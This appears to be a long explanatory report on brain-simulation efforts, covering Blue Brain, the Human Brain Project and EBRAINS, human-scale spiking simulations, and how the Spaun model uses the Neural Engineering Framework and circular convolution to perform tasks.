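The project released the touch-cortex model in 2023, and the final versions of the two main papers appeared in January 2026. *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part I, anatomy)* (Reimann, Bolaños-Puchet and colleagues, 2026) compared the model's inferred wiring with electron microscopy data. The positions of the neurons' branches correctly predicted where one class of inhibitory neuron forms its synapses, but not where two other classes do. The team therefore made a second version of the wiring with extra targeting rules. *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part II)* (Isbister, Ecker and colleagues, 2026) found that the new wiring strengthened responses in the upper layers and delayed them in every layer.

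At first, this circuit was silent. Its neurons lacked most of the input they would receive in an animal, so Isbister and colleagues injected random background signals. They adjusted ten parameters until each group of neurons fired at a chosen fraction of the rate seen in living animals. They then simulated whisker touches by activating 5 to 15 percent of the thalamic fibres entering one column, using spike times recorded in real animals. They tested 72 combinations of settings and kept the 21 whose responses were similar enough to recordings, so the good match with whisker data is partly a result of selection.

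The team could run experiments in the model that are impossible in an animal. Other researchers had used light to silence pyramidal cells in layer 4 of the cortex and found that this weakened responses in layers 2 and 3. Silencing a cell blocks all its outputs, so they could not tell whether layer 4 excites the upper layers directly or acts through inhibitory neurons. Isbister and colleagues cut only the direct connections in the simulation, and responses in the upper layers fell by almost the same amount. They predict that layer 4 affects the upper layers mainly through these direct connections.

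In another experiment, the researchers encoded a series of zeros and ones as stimulation of pyramidal cells and measured how much information about the series appeared in the spikes of nearby inhibitory neurons. They detected little when they stimulated ten cells, but the information was clearly detectable when they stimulated 1,000. The researchers again did the decoding, and the circuit did not use the message, so the experiment only resembled a communication task.

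The project came closest to learning in its work on plasticity. In 2022 it published a rule for how synapses between pyramidal cells strengthen or weaken depending on calcium inside the receiving cell. A single set of parameters reproduced experimental results from several kinds of pyramidal cell. *Blue Brain's Scientific Milestones* also lists a 2024 study in which Ecker and colleagues added plasticity to a large cortical circuit. They presented patterns of thalamic input and found that synaptic changes depended on which neurons fired together, how synapses clustered on dendrites and how the network was connected. Experience altered the circuit, which is part of what learning requires. But the circuit received no reward or error signal and controlled no behaviour, so the study could not show that the changes made it better at any task.

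### How the project ended

Blue Brain closed in December 2024. EPFL's *Blue Brain at Neuroscience 2024* (2024) credits it with nearly 300 publications, a petabyte of data, more than 260 public repositories and over 5,000 reconstructed neuron shapes.

The Blue Brain Project judged its mission accomplished. Its *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished* defines this as overcoming most of the major obstacles to semi-automated reconstruction of model mouse brains, along with parts of rat and human brains. It describes achievements in organising data, modelling cells, writing supercomputer software and developing methods for simulated experiments, none of which requires a model to perform a task. It also explains that the models represent average tissue and are not exact copies of any one animal's brain.

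The Swiss federal government paid for the Blue Brain Project, with oversight from the board that runs the country's federal institutes of technology. The project's public funding summary gives no total. The European Union also supported the 2015 reconstruction through the Human Brain Project. Much of the reconstruction's data came from experiments in Israel between 1996 and 2002, which the US Office of Naval Research had supported.

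The Open Brain Institute, an independent non-profit foundation, took over in 2025. It offers virtual laboratories where researchers can explore the models, build their own versions and run experiments on them.

### A research instrument without a task

Defenders of Blue Brain say it was a research instrument and never an attempt to build AI. The project's stated aim was to establish simulation as a way to study the brain alongside experiments, theory and clinical work. Reimann and colleagues say their approach emphasises anatomical completeness over implementing a specific hypothesis. Markram's public predictions about simulating a human brain were much bolder, but the value of the published models does not depend on them. Building the 2015 circuit exposed errors in published cell densities and synaptic strengths, and the layer 4 experiment isolated a pathway that no one can yet isolate in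 an animal.

Eliasmith's objection to large models without behaviour also applies here. If a circuit only has to fire in a lifelike way, many incorrect circuits will pass the test. The touch-cortex model's original wiring, for example, passed the comparison with whisker recordings even though it put many inhibitory synapses in the wrong places, a mistake that only electron microscopy revealed.

Blue Brain provides almost no evidence for or against the hybrid path. The team never connected a circuit to a problem and let it learn, so the project didn't show whether copying cortical structure produces a useful ability.

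## What did the Human Brain Project promise, and what did it deliver?

While the Blue Brain team was still modelling rat cortex, Henry Markram and European partners proposed a much larger project to simulate the human brain on supercomputers at every level of biological organisation. In the Human Brain Project (2010) proposal, they argued that databases alone could not show how the brain's parts together support behaviour and cognition.

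In January 2013 the European Commission chose the project as one of two ten-year "flagships" (the other was about graphene). McGill University's *The Human Brain Project winner of the largest European scientific funding competition* described the goal as reconstructing the brain "piece by piece" in computer models, which would lead to new treatments and new kinds of computers and robots. The grant record in CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, gives the final aim as understanding the brain and its diseases "and ultimately to emulate its computational capabilities". Markram went further, saying the project could simulate a human brain at the level of cells within a decade.

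The project combined two groups with different methods. One had formed around Blue Brain and built models from measured parts. The other came from earlier European projects, including BrainScaleS. *In Silico, Computer Simulations from Neurons up to the Whole Brain*, by a member of the second group, describes the group's method as extracting principles from experiments, writing them as equations and building circuits that follow them, which is very close to the hybrid path.

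The McGill announcement put the cost at €1.19 billion, though most accounts round this to €1 billion. The Commission planned to provide only about half. Researchers would have to raise the rest from national funders and other sources, through "partnering projects" that the Human Brain Project's managers would then have to accept. The project eventually received €607 million, including €406 million from the EU, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*.

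### The dispute of 2014

The project started in October 2013 under a three-person executive committee led by Markram. Within months, the committee produced a plan for the next phase that ended research on monkeys and limited experiments mainly to human brain imaging and atlases. It also dissolved the cognitive neuroscience programme, which studied abilities such as perception, memory and decision-making. The programme's 18 principal investigators, including its director, resigned.

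On 7 July 2014, more than 150 neuroscientists sent the Commission an *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014). They argued that the project's approach was too narrow and its management closed and inflexible, and they asked for a transparent review. If the review could not fix these problems, they wanted the money to go to individual research grants. They also threatened to boycott the partnering projects, which could have cost the Human Brain Project about half its budget. By September the letter had more than 750 signatures.

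In *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?*, Frégnac and Laurent (2014) made the scientific case against the new plan. They said large simulations make little sense unless data constrain them and researchers use them to test precise hypotheses. The project had no detailed connectome to guide its simulations and no biological hypotheses to test. Supporters compared it to the Human Genome Project, which many biologists had also criticised at first, but Frégnac and Laurent replied that the genome project had a well-defined goal.

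Removing cognitive neuroscience also made the project's aim harder to achieve, because the researchers who studied the brain's capabilities left.

Markram attributed part of the conflict to a dispute over how to divide the money. He also said some neuroscientists "were not ready to be united under a single vision".

The project's board agreed to mediation and, according to a Human Brain Project (2015) presentation, appointed Wolfgang Marquardt of the Jülich research centre in Germany to chair it. The mediators' report, published in March 2015, recommended that the project:

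- set concrete objectives that it could achieve in the time available, and concentrate on fewer activities
- bring back cognitive and systems neuroscience
- reserve part of the budget for open competitions
- describe its mission to the public clearly and faithfully

The board had already voted on 26 February to disband the executive committee (*Changes on the horizon for Europe's Human Brain Project*, Physics Today, 2015), and a larger board took over. In May the Human Brain Project invited outside groups to compete for places in a new cognitive neuroscience programme with a planned budget of €8.9 million. Katrin Amunts, a brain anatomist at Jülich, became scientific director in 2016. The project gradually shifted from trying to simulate the brain to building shared tools for studying it.

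### EBRAINS and the brain atlases

The project's main product is EBRAINS, an online platform where researchers can find brain data, atlases and simulation software, and run models on supercomputers. *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024), written by a panel of five experts appointed by the Commission, reports about 160 tools, more than 1,000 datasets and over 10,000 users. The panel cautioned that the user figures do not separate regular users from people who logged in once.

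The best-known resource on EBRAINS is an atlas of the human brain. Researchers cut donated brains into slices 20 micrometres thick, stained the cell bodies and drew borders between areas where the arrangement of cells changed. The atlas covers more than 200 areas and, because brains vary, gives the probability that a given point belongs to each one. It is very useful for locating things in the brain, but it isn't a connectome and can't be run as a simulation of individual neurons.

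In 2026 EBRAINS has a central office and eleven national nodes, but still depends heavily on temporary grants. The largest, a €38 million project called EBRAINS 2.0, ends on 31 December 2026. A smaller one began in June to turn EBRAINS into a permanent European consortium by the end of November 2027. The Commission has also offered a single grant of €32 million to run and extend EBRAINS, with applications due in June 2026. The call, *Implementing digital services to empower neuroscience research for health*, includes a new shared platform for testing brain-inspired AI, which continues the original technological ambition on a smaller scale.

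### Models for epilepsy surgery

When drugs don't control a person's epilepsy, surgeons may try to remove the tissue where seizures begin. A model called the Virtual Epileptic Patient is meant to help them find it. Researchers use MRI scans to divide the patient's brain into regions and estimate the nerve tracts between them. They represent each region by equations that can switch between normal and seizure-like activity. A statistical method then adjusts the model until its simulated seizures match recordings from electrodes in the patient's brain, and the fitted values indicate which regions are probably starting the seizures.

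A clinical trial called EPINOV, which began in June 2019, recruited 356 patients in France to test whether this improves surgery. Pipa and colleagues were still awaiting its results in 2024.

The virtual patient can be useful without any cognitive ability, because a surgeon only needs it to show where the seizures start. Pipa and colleagues say the project's whole-brain models "currently lack the capacity to represent functionally meaningful processes such as cognition".

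### SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS

The project also supported two computers designed to run networks of spiking neurons. SpiNNaker, developed in Manchester, links very large numbers of simple digital processors that exchange short messages representing spikes. It runs in real time, which suits robots. BrainScaleS, based in Heidelberg, uses analog circuits whose voltages behave like those of neurons. It runs about 10,000 times faster than a brain, so researchers can study slow processes such as learning in much less time.

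Both machines began in earlier projects. The Human Brain Project mainly contributed software that let outside researchers use them, along with support for second versions of the hardware. SpiNNaker was the first machine to run Jülich's model of a cortical microcircuit in real time, and a company in Dresden now sells SpiNNaker's successor.

These computers copy a few principles of the brain, such as communicating by spikes and keeping memory close to processing. These principles can save time and energy, but they don't give the computer any abilities. Those depend on the network someone runs on it, as with any computer.

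### Learning rules such as e-prop

Engineers usually use a method called backpropagation through time to train networks that have feedback loops. The computer stores everything the network did during a task, then works backwards from the error to calculate how much each connection contributed to it. Brains almost certainly cannot replay their activity backwards like this, so project researchers looked for learning rules that a network could apply as it runs.

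The best known is e-prop, which Bellec, Scherr and colleagues introduced in *A solution to the learning dilemma for recurrent networks of spiking neurons* (2020). Each synapse keeps an eligibility trace, a fading record of how its recent input affected the receiving neuron. Meanwhile, each neuron receives a learning signal that indicates how its activity should have differed. The change in a synapse's strength is the product of the two, added up over time:

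Δw_ji = −η · Σ_t L_j(t) · e_ji(t)

Here w_ji is the strength of the synapse from neuron i to neuron j, e_ji is the synapse's trace, L_j is the learning signal for neuron j, and η sets the size of each step. Suppose a synapse helps a neuron fire, and half a second later the network gives a wrong answer. The synapse's trace has faded but is still above zero, so the learning signal changes the synapse's strength. A synapse with no recent input has no trace, so its strength stays the same.

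Networks of spiking neurons trained with e-prop learned to recognise speech sounds nearly as well as those trained with backpropagation through time. Networks trained with a reward-based version of e-prop also played the Atari game Pong.

Very little of e-prop was copied from the brain's anatomy. The neurons were leaky integrate-and-fire units, some with a threshold that rose after each spike, as it does in many real neurons. Experiments on real synapses and on chemicals such as dopamine inspired the traces and learning signals. But the researchers did not take the connections from a brain map, and they derived the learning rule mathematically as an approximation to backpropagation. E-prop therefore succeeded by borrowing principles from the brain, and it isn't evidence that copying the brain works without understanding it.

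### Robots with brain models

The Neurorobotics Platform let researchers connect a brain model to a real or simulated robot, so that the robot's movements changed the model's next sensory input. Pipa and colleagues describe several experiments with robots and simulated agents.

| Experiment | Task | What came from the brain | Source of the skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhiskEye, a robot with cameras and whiskers | Combining sight and touch | Predictive coding, a theory that the cortex predicts its own input | Training to reduce prediction errors |
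| Simulated robot hand | Manipulating an object with its fingers | Network layout based on brain areas | Reinforcement learning |
| Robot arm | Moving precisely despite unpredictable delays | Circuit layout of the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement | Synapses that change in response to movement errors |
| Model of the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex | Remembering which place to visit next | Division of labour between the two regions | Learned maps of the space and the task |

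The robots did more than the Blue Brain circuits, because some of them corrected their movements using their senses and improved with experience. Those robots reached the levels for closed-loop behaviour and learning on the ladder of abilities described earlier.

The arm's design draws the most on anatomy. In a real cerebellum, many thin fibres carrying information about the body converge on each output neuron, while signals about errors arrive by a separate route. The model has this arrangement and depends on it to learn. But David Marr had proposed a theory in 1969 of how this layout could learn movements, so the builders already had a good idea of what it was for.

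In the other experiments, researchers copied the brain's broad layout and relied on training for the details. The evaluation reports no comparisons with equally trained networks that had a different layout, so these robots provide only weak evidence that brain-like structure helps.

### How experts judged the project

Pipa and colleagues judged the project very favourably overall, concluding that it had a "transformative impact" on several fields, exceeded nine of its 15 performance targets and produced over 3,000 publications. All five had taken part in earlier reviews of the project, and the interviewees they list came from within it. They therefore knew the work well, but were partly judging a project they had helped to steer. EBRAINS's *Independent expert report*, a press release, called their conclusion "strongly positive".

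The detailed chapters are more critical. The panel found that the early cognitive research produced no major breakthroughs and that the AI work was fragmented and had little direct effect on the applications in the original proposal. It also said the project never developed a successful overall strategy for robotics.

Critics made similar complaints in Scientific American. Frégnac, who had stayed in the project, said, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain." Fred Wolf, a theoretical neurophysicist who left after signing the open letter, had expected a conceptual breakthrough from ten years of work and didn't see one. John Ngai, who directs the US government's BRAIN Initiative, defended the emphasis on gathering data and called EBRAINS a valuable tool.

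Much of this disagreement comes from treating separate questions as one. The project clearly produced useful science. The atlas, the simulation software and the epilepsy model are all valuable, whatever happens in the EPINOV trial. It is harder to say whether they justified the cost, because individual grants, which the signatories of the open letter preferred, might have paid for equally good work.

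The project did not simulate a human brain, at least in the sense that Markram promised. Its whole-brain models treat regions as units, and its models that simulate individual neurons cover only parts of the brain. One of the larger cellular reconstructions, of the hippocampal region CA1, has about 5 million neurons, a tiny fraction of the number in a human brain.

There is also no good evidence that the project produced cognition by copying structure. The most anatomically detailed models performed no cognitive tasks, and the systems that did perform tasks relied on training or on a theory of what the copied circuit was for. The project never properly tested the hybrid path's central assumption, because it did not train detailed copies of brain circuits and rewired controls on the same task.

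## Does a larger simulation do more?

While the Human Brain Project turned towards shared tools, other teams built larger and larger simulations. In September 2026 a Chinese team ran a network of 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has. The network had no task to perform, and the same is true of every run in the table below.

The table also includes one simulation that researchers at Jülich in Germany have planned. A "point" neuron, such as the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, has no shape. A dash means the team's description gives no speed.

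| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Source of the wiring | Computing time per simulated second | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM "cat-scale" cortex, 2009 | 1.6 billion | About 10 trillion | Point | Statistics from cat cortex | About 11 minutes at a low firing rate | None |
| K computer, 2013 | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | Point | Random | 40 minutes | None |
| One human hemisphere, Jülich, 2024 | 3.5 million | 42 billion | Point | Cortical statistics and estimated long-range links | – | None |
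| Mouse cortex on Fugaku, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | Compartmental | Databases of mouse cell types and connections | Up to 32 seconds | None |
| Human-brain-sized network on LineShine, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Point | Estimated from MRI scans | – | None |
| Human-cortex-sized network on JUPITER, planned | 20 billion | 100 trillion | Point | Random in the published estimate | Not yet run | None announced |

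### The dispute over "cat-scale"

In November 2009, Dharmendra Modha's team at IBM announced a simulation that exceeded the scale of a cat's cortex. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) reports that it had 1.617 billion neurons and ran on 147,456 processors with 144 terabytes of memory. The title of IBM's paper, which *CORTEX* (2024) lists among its references, gives the number of synapses as 10 trillion.

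The simulation's speed depended on how often its neurons fired. At an average of one spike per second, it ran 643 times slower than real time, so one second of activity took almost 11 minutes to simulate. At five spikes per second, it would have taken about 54 minutes.

Henry Markram, whose Blue Brain Project also used IBM supercomputers, sent IBM's chief technology officer an open letter calling the claim a hoax. He objected that IBM's simulated neurons were points, without branches or detailed ion channels, and that the model did not come close to even an ant's brain. He also pointed out that Eugene Izhikevich had simulated 100 billion such points in 2005. IBM stood by the work.

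Modha and Markram were using different measures. Modha used "scale" to mean the number of neurons and synapses, and by that measure the network was cat-scale. Markram cared about biological detail, and he was right that the term could easily make people imagine something much more like a cat. But more detail wouldn't have shown whether the network could do anything a cat does, such as recognise a mouse. Blue Brain's circuits were far more detailed, and they had no task either.

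### From the K computer to a mouse cortex

In 2013, Japanese and German researchers simulated 1.73 billion neurons on 82,944 processors of the K computer in Kobe, as The Conversation's *Japanese supercomputer takes big byte out of the brain* describes. They connected the neurons at random because they wanted to test the software and the machine. According to *K computer is unleashed for largest neuronal network simulation ever* (2014), the network was about 1 percent the size of the human brain's, and simulating one second of activity took 40 minutes.

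Markus Diesmann, one of the project's leaders at Jülich, told Medical Xpress (2013) that exascale computers, which perform at least a billion billion operations a second, would make it possible to simulate the whole brain at the level of neurons and synapses. He hoped they would arrive within a decade. His forecast about size has held up well.

Jülich's 2024 hemisphere model has 3.5 million neurons, while one hemisphere of a real human cortex has roughly 10 billion, or about 3,000 times as many. EBRAINS's *Spiking neural networks reach a new level* explains that the researchers represented each area of cortex by a single microcircuit, adapted from a model of less than a square millimetre of tissue. They compared the model's activity with recordings of single neurons and with brain scans of people at rest. They also added a single spike and found that its effects spread almost as fast as the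 delays along the network's connections allowed.

The 2025 mouse cortex simulation has far fewer neurons than the K computer's network but partly meets Markram's objection. The Allen Institute in Seattle and several Japanese partners ran it on Fugaku, the K computer's successor. The model covers 86 brain regions and draws on the institute's databases of cell types and connections. Anton Arkhipov, who worked on it, told GeekWire that each neuron has hundreds of compartments. If the average were 200, the model would have 1.8 billion compartments, slightly more than the K computer's network had neurons.

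The simulation's neurons are still simpler than Blue Brain's. According to Neulite's *Publication* page, they are "perisomatic" models, which have active ion channels only around the cell body and treat the branches as passive cables. The simulation also has no plasticity or neuromodulation and very little sensory input. Arkhipov thinks a whole monkey brain with 6 billion neurons could fit on Fugaku, but he cautions that running a model on a supercomputer doesn't make it "complete or accurate".

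### What has run at human scale

*Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, December 2025) describes a faster way to build very large networks. A large network has to be split among many GPUs, the processors that also train most modern AI. Each GPU needs a list of which of its neurons receive spikes from neurons on other GPUs, and exchanging these lists among thousands of GPUs takes a long time.

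Their method avoids the exchange. For each pair of GPUs, the sender and the receiver start identical random-number generators from the same seed, so both produce the same list of connected neurons. When a neuron fires, the sending GPU transmits only the neuron's position in the list. The receiving GPU looks up that position and delivers the spike to the right targets.

The researchers first tried this on a model of 32 areas of macaque cortex with 4.1 million neurons. Building the network took 56 seconds, down from 686, but the simulation ran about 15 times slower than real time, hardly faster than before.

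They then ran random networks of increasing size on Leonardo, a supercomputer in Italy. The largest had 230 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses and used 1,024 GPUs. The computing centre's rules didn't allow bigger runs, so the researchers used just four GPUs to estimate what larger networks would require. Each GPU built the part of the network it would hold in a much larger machine, but the rest of the network didn't exist. This gives a reasonable estimate of memory use and construction time, but no spikes travelled between neurons, so it can't show how the full network would behave or how fast it would run.

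The figures for JUPITER, Jülich's exascale computer, are a further extrapolation. Golosio and colleagues calculated from its hardware that it could hold 20 billion neurons, 87 times as many as they had simulated, and 100 trillion synapses. Tangermann reported in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* that the team had demonstrated that such a network could run on JUPITER, which is a stronger claim than the paper's.

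No public report of the full run seems to have appeared by early December 2026. NVIDIA's *At ISC, JUPITER Shows What Exascale Science Looks Like* presented the machine's scientific work in June, but the brain project it described was CytoNet, an AI model trained on images of brain tissue. The planned network may have fewer connections than a real cortex. Golosio and colleagues equate 35 trillion connections with about 10 percent of those in the human cortex, which implies a total of about 350 trillion.

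*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) has already simulated 86 billion leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. RIKEN, the Japanese research institute, earlier presented a run with 45 billion neurons and 35 trillion synapses, and Fudan University's 2024 model had 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses.

Feng and colleagues used MRI scans to divide the brain into about 20,000 small volumes. They gave each volume neurons in proportion to its grey matter and estimated what share of its connections went to each of the others. The scans can't show which individual neurons connect, so the program connected neurons at random within the estimated proportions.

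The team plotted the spikes of 5,638 neurons from the touch area under "normal" and "epilepsy" settings. Firing was more irregular and clustered in the epilepsy version, but the researchers described this difference from the plots and did not test it against patient recordings. They also acknowledged an apparent mismatch between the output of spiking simulations and functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen. The evidence for even realistic dynamics is therefore weaker for the largest simulation than for Blue Brain's far smaller circuit, which made a successful prediction about calcium.

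### Memory and speed

Storing one ordinary number for a synapse, such as its strength, takes at least 4 bytes of memory. At that rate, 100 trillion synapses need 400 terabytes. In practice they need much more, because the program also has to store where each synapse leads and how long a spike takes to arrive.

The Leonardo runs suggest a more realistic figure. Each GPU had 64 gigabytes of memory and held 2.53 billion synapses, so the whole simulation used at most 25 bytes per synapse. At that rate, 100 trillion synapses would need 2.5 petabytes. The LineShine model needed at least 4,608 of the machine's nodes, which together have about 2.65 petabytes of memory, fairly close to this estimate.

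Feng and colleagues also developed a way to avoid storing synapses. Whenever a neuron fires, the program can regenerate its connections from a random seed, use them and then discard them. In a test on less than 1 percent of the brain's regions, combining this method with a more compact index reduced memory use by 78 percent.

The method works only when synapses never change. Once learning has strengthened a synapse, that synapse no longer matches the one the seed produces, so the program has to store the difference. Using the method to fit more neurons into memory therefore means giving up some or all of the network's ability to learn. The LineShine model had no plasticity anyway, because the team thought there was too little biological evidence to set the parameters for it across the whole brain.

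Speed also limits what a simulated network could learn. At 32 times slower than real time, an hour of activity in the mouse cortex takes 32 hours on Fugaku. If a mouse needed a week of practice to learn a task, the simulation would need 32 weeks, or more than seven months, on one of the world's fastest computers. *Digital Twin Brain* lists a slightly larger simulation on the K computer that took 2,482 seconds per simulated second. At that rate, an hour of activity would take 103 days.

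Simulations spend much of this time delivering spikes. If the 20 billion neurons planned for JUPITER each had 5,000 synapses and fired eight times a second, the computer would have to deliver 800 trillion signals for every second of brain time. Feng and colleagues report that the LineShine run took just under 50 minutes of computation but don't state how much brain time it covered, so readers can't calculate its speed relative to a living brain.

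### Do large networks behave differently?

Diesmann, who leads the JUPITER effort, argues that "large networks can do qualitatively different things than small ones", a remark Tangermann quotes from New Scientist. Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex replied in the same article that a brain-sized simulation is still not a simulation of the brain.

Good evidence supports Diesmann's claim if it is about patterns of activity. EBRAINS describes a Jülich model of a patch of cortex four millimetres on each side, which produced travelling waves like those in real brains. The earlier model it was based on covered less than a square millimetre and had no such waves. Distant neurons were also less likely to connect in the larger model, so size wasn't the only change, but a wave needs room to travel.

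Small networks can also distort how neurons fire together. If each neuron receives 10,000 inputs chosen at random from a network of 100,000 neurons, any two neurons will share about 1,000 inputs, which makes the pair more likely to fire at the same time. In a random network of 20 billion neurons, they would share almost none. A modeller could reduce the overlap by giving each neuron fewer inputs, but that would change the network's activity in other ways. A full-sized model may therefore be the only way to reproduce some of these correlations accurately.

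But waves and shared firing are only dynamics, and even these don't always change with network size. Blue Brain's calcium transition, for example, stopped shifting above a certain size.

Saying that larger networks are more capable is a much bigger claim. Artificial neural networks often gain abilities as they grow, but their builders train them, and the training sets their connections. None of the teams in the table trained its network to perform a task. Spaun, the subject of the next section, performs its eight tasks with fewer neurons than the Jülich hemisphere model and about 34,000 times fewer than the LineShine network.

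Researchers could test the stronger claim by building networks of several sizes by the same rules, training them on the same task and looking for an ability that appears only above a certain size. At the speed of the mouse cortex simulation, training alone could take months.

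## How does Spaun perform its tasks, and where does its ability come from?

Spaun (Semantic Pointer Architecture Unified Network) can recognise handwritten digits, remember lists and solve simple reasoning problems. Eliasmith's group published it in *Science* in 2012.

Spaun's 2.5 million leaky integrate-and-fire neurons have about 8 billion connections between them. The group trained some of these connections and calculated the rest, rather than copying them from a wiring map.

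### From the eye to the arm

Spaun has one eye, which cannot move, and one arm. The eye receives 28-by-28-pixel images, each shown for 150 milliseconds and followed by a blank of the same length. A run begins with the letter A and a number that specifies the task. For example, the sequence A 3 [ 0 1 5 8 7 3 ] ? is an instruction to remember six digits and write them down when the question mark appears.

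A visual hierarchy first compresses each image from 784 pixel values to 50 numbers. Its layers represent successive visual areas of the cortex, ending with the inferior temporal cortex. According to *Eliasmith 2012 supplemental I* (2012), a reader's notes on the paper's supplement, the group trained these layers on natural images, and only the last layer used spiking neurons.

Two handwritten 2s produce slightly different sets of 50 numbers. An "information encoding" module converts both into the same pattern, which stands for the concept TWO. Working memory can store this pattern. When Spaun has to respond, an "information decoding" module extracts an item from memory, and a motor module converts it into a plan for drawing the digit. The motor hierarchy expands the plan into the forces needed at each joint of the arm, which has simulated mass and inertia.

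Spaun needs two other modules only for certain tasks. One computes how the contents of two memory stores are related, which lets Spaun find patterns. The other evaluates rewards in a gambling task.

### How the basal ganglia route information

Each task uses a different combination of modules, so Spaun has to control which module sends its contents where. It does this with models of the thalamus and the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that help to select actions.

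The designers wrote the routing rules by hand. Stewart, Choo and Eliasmith (2012), in *Spaun*, give the ones for digit recognition:

1. If the image is an A, put a question mark in the memory store that holds the current task.
2. If that store contains a question mark, replace it with the next image, which is the task number.
3. If the image is an opening bracket, let information flow from the encoding module into working memory.
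4. If the image is a question mark and the task number is 1, send the contents of working memory to the motor system.

The connections from the cortex to the striatum, the input stage of the basal ganglia, measure how well each rule's conditions match the current activity. The output neurons of the basal ganglia normally fire continuously and suppress the thalamus. According to the documentation for Nengo, the software the Waterloo group uses to build its models, the output for the best-matching action falls almost silent while the others stay active. This releases one part of the thalamus, which opens the corresponding route through the cortex.

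The layout and timing of this circuit come from biology. *Dynamic Behaviour of a Spiking Model of Action Selection* (Stewart, Choo and Eliasmith, 2010) set the circuit's parameters from neurological data and found that it could select an action in 14 milliseconds. Spaun's rules, however, do not come from anatomy. They are all present from the start, so Spaun can switch tasks whenever a new task number appears, without any change by an experimenter.

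### The Neural Engineering Framework

The group calculated the connections with a method called the Neural Engineering Framework (NEF). It treats the activity of a group of neurons as a code for a vector, which is simply a list of numbers. Each neuron i has a preferred vector e_i and fires most when the group represents something similar to it:

a_i = G_i[α_i (e_i · x) + b_i]

Here x is the vector that the group represents, and e_i · x measures how similar x is to the neuron's preferred vector, e_i. The gain α_i sets how strongly the neuron responds, b_i is a constant background current, and G_i converts the total current into a firing rate, a_i. The designers choose the preferred vectors at random, so the neurons in a group respond differently to the same x.

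Decoding goes in the opposite direction. The estimate of x is a weighted sum of the firing rates:

x̂ = Σ_i a_i d_i

The weights d_i are called decoders. The NEF chooses the ones that minimise the average squared difference between x and x̂ over the range of values that the group should represent. The solution is:

d = Γ⁻¹Υ, where Γ_ij = ∫ a_i a_j dx and Υ_j = ∫ a_j x dx

Γ measures how much the neurons' responses overlap, and Υ how each neuron's activity varies with x. In practice, modellers also penalise large decoders (*Passive nonlinear dendritic interactions as a general computational resource*, 2019), which makes the estimate less sensitive to noise.

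Suppose a second group should represent x multiplied by a matrix M. The connection from neuron i in the first group to neuron j in the second has the strength:

ω_ij = α_j e_j · (M d_i)

For example, two neurons can represent a number x between −1 and 1. The first fires at 100x spikes a second when x is positive, the second fires at −100x when x is negative, and each is otherwise silent. Multiplying their firing rates by the decoders 0.01 and −0.01, respectively, and adding the results gives exactly x. If x is 0.3, the first neuron fires 30 times a second and the second is silent, so the result is 30 × 0.01 = 0.3.

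Suppose a third neuron, with a gain of 100 and a preferred direction of 1, should respond to 2x. The formula gives a connection of 100 × 2 × 0.01 = 2 from the first neuron and −2 from the second. When x is 0.3, the third neuron receives 30 × 2 = 60, which is its gain times 0.6, the intended value of 2x. The formula gives the connections directly, so the network doesn't need training.

To compute a nonlinear function f(x), the designer replaces x with f(x) in the formula for Υ and gets a different set of decoders. How accurately they compute f(x) depends on the neurons. The best approximation of x² that the two neurons in this example can give is 0.75|x|, which is 0.75 instead of 1 when x is 1. A larger group of neurons with more varied responses would come closer.

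The same method can make a memory. If a group of neurons connects back to itself and M leaves x unchanged, the group's own activity keeps it representing x after the input stops. The decoding is never perfect, so the stored value gradually drifts.

### Semantic pointers and binding

The vectors that move between Spaun's modules are called semantic pointers. In programming, a pointer is a short address that a program uses to find a larger piece of data. A semantic pointer also stands in for something larger, such as an image, but it is a compressed version of that thing, and similar things have similar pointers. The 50 numbers that represent a handwritten 2 therefore preserve some information about its shape.

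To remember a list, Spaun has to store the order of the digits as well as the digits themselves. Adding the vectors for ONE and TWO would not be enough, because the sum is the same in either order. Spaun first binds each digit to a vector for its position, using an operation called circular convolution:

(v ⊛ w)_i = Σ_j v_j w_(i−j)

Both i and j run from 0 to D − 1, where D is the length of the vectors, and negative indices wrap around to the end. For vectors of length three, the first component of the result is v₀w₀ + v₁w₂ + v₂w₁.

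Take (0, 1, 0) as the position and (2, 5, 3) as the item:

- First component: 0 × 2 + 1 × 3 + 0 × 5 = 3
- Second component: 0 × 5 + 1 × 2 + 0 × 3 = 2
- Third component: 0 × 3 + 1 × 5 + 0 × 2 = 5

Binding the item (2, 5, 3) with the position vector (0, 1, 0) gives (3, 2, 5). To recover the item, Spaun binds this result with an approximate inverse of the position vector. Nengo's *Introduction to the Semantic Pointer Architecture* explains that the inverse keeps the first component and reverses the order of the rest, so (0, 1, 0) becomes (0, 0, 1). Binding (0, 0, 1) with (3, 2, 5) gives (2, 5, 3), the original item.

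Recovery is exact here because (0, 1, 0) only shifts the numbers around. With the longer random vectors that these models usually use, it is approximate. To store 4, 3, 2, 6, Spaun adds four bound pairs into a single vector:

M = FOUR ⊛ P1 + THREE ⊛ P2 + TWO ⊛ P3 + SIX ⊛ P4

Unbinding P1 from M gives FOUR plus leftovers from the other three pairs. The leftovers usually don't resemble any digit, so the model can identify FOUR as the closest match and send it to the motor system. It then does the same for P2, P3 and P4.

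Adding a second item to the small example shows how this can go wrong. Binding (1, 0, 4) to the position (0, 0, 1) gives (0, 4, 1), and adding this to (3, 2, 5) gives a memory of (3, 6, 6). Reading the first position gives (6, 6, 3), which has a similarity of 0.92 to the correct item and 0.49 to the other, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. But reading the second position gives (6, 3, 6), which has a similarity of 0.81 to both items, so we can't reliably tell which one was there. Longer vectors reduce this interference but don't remove it, and longer lists make it worse.

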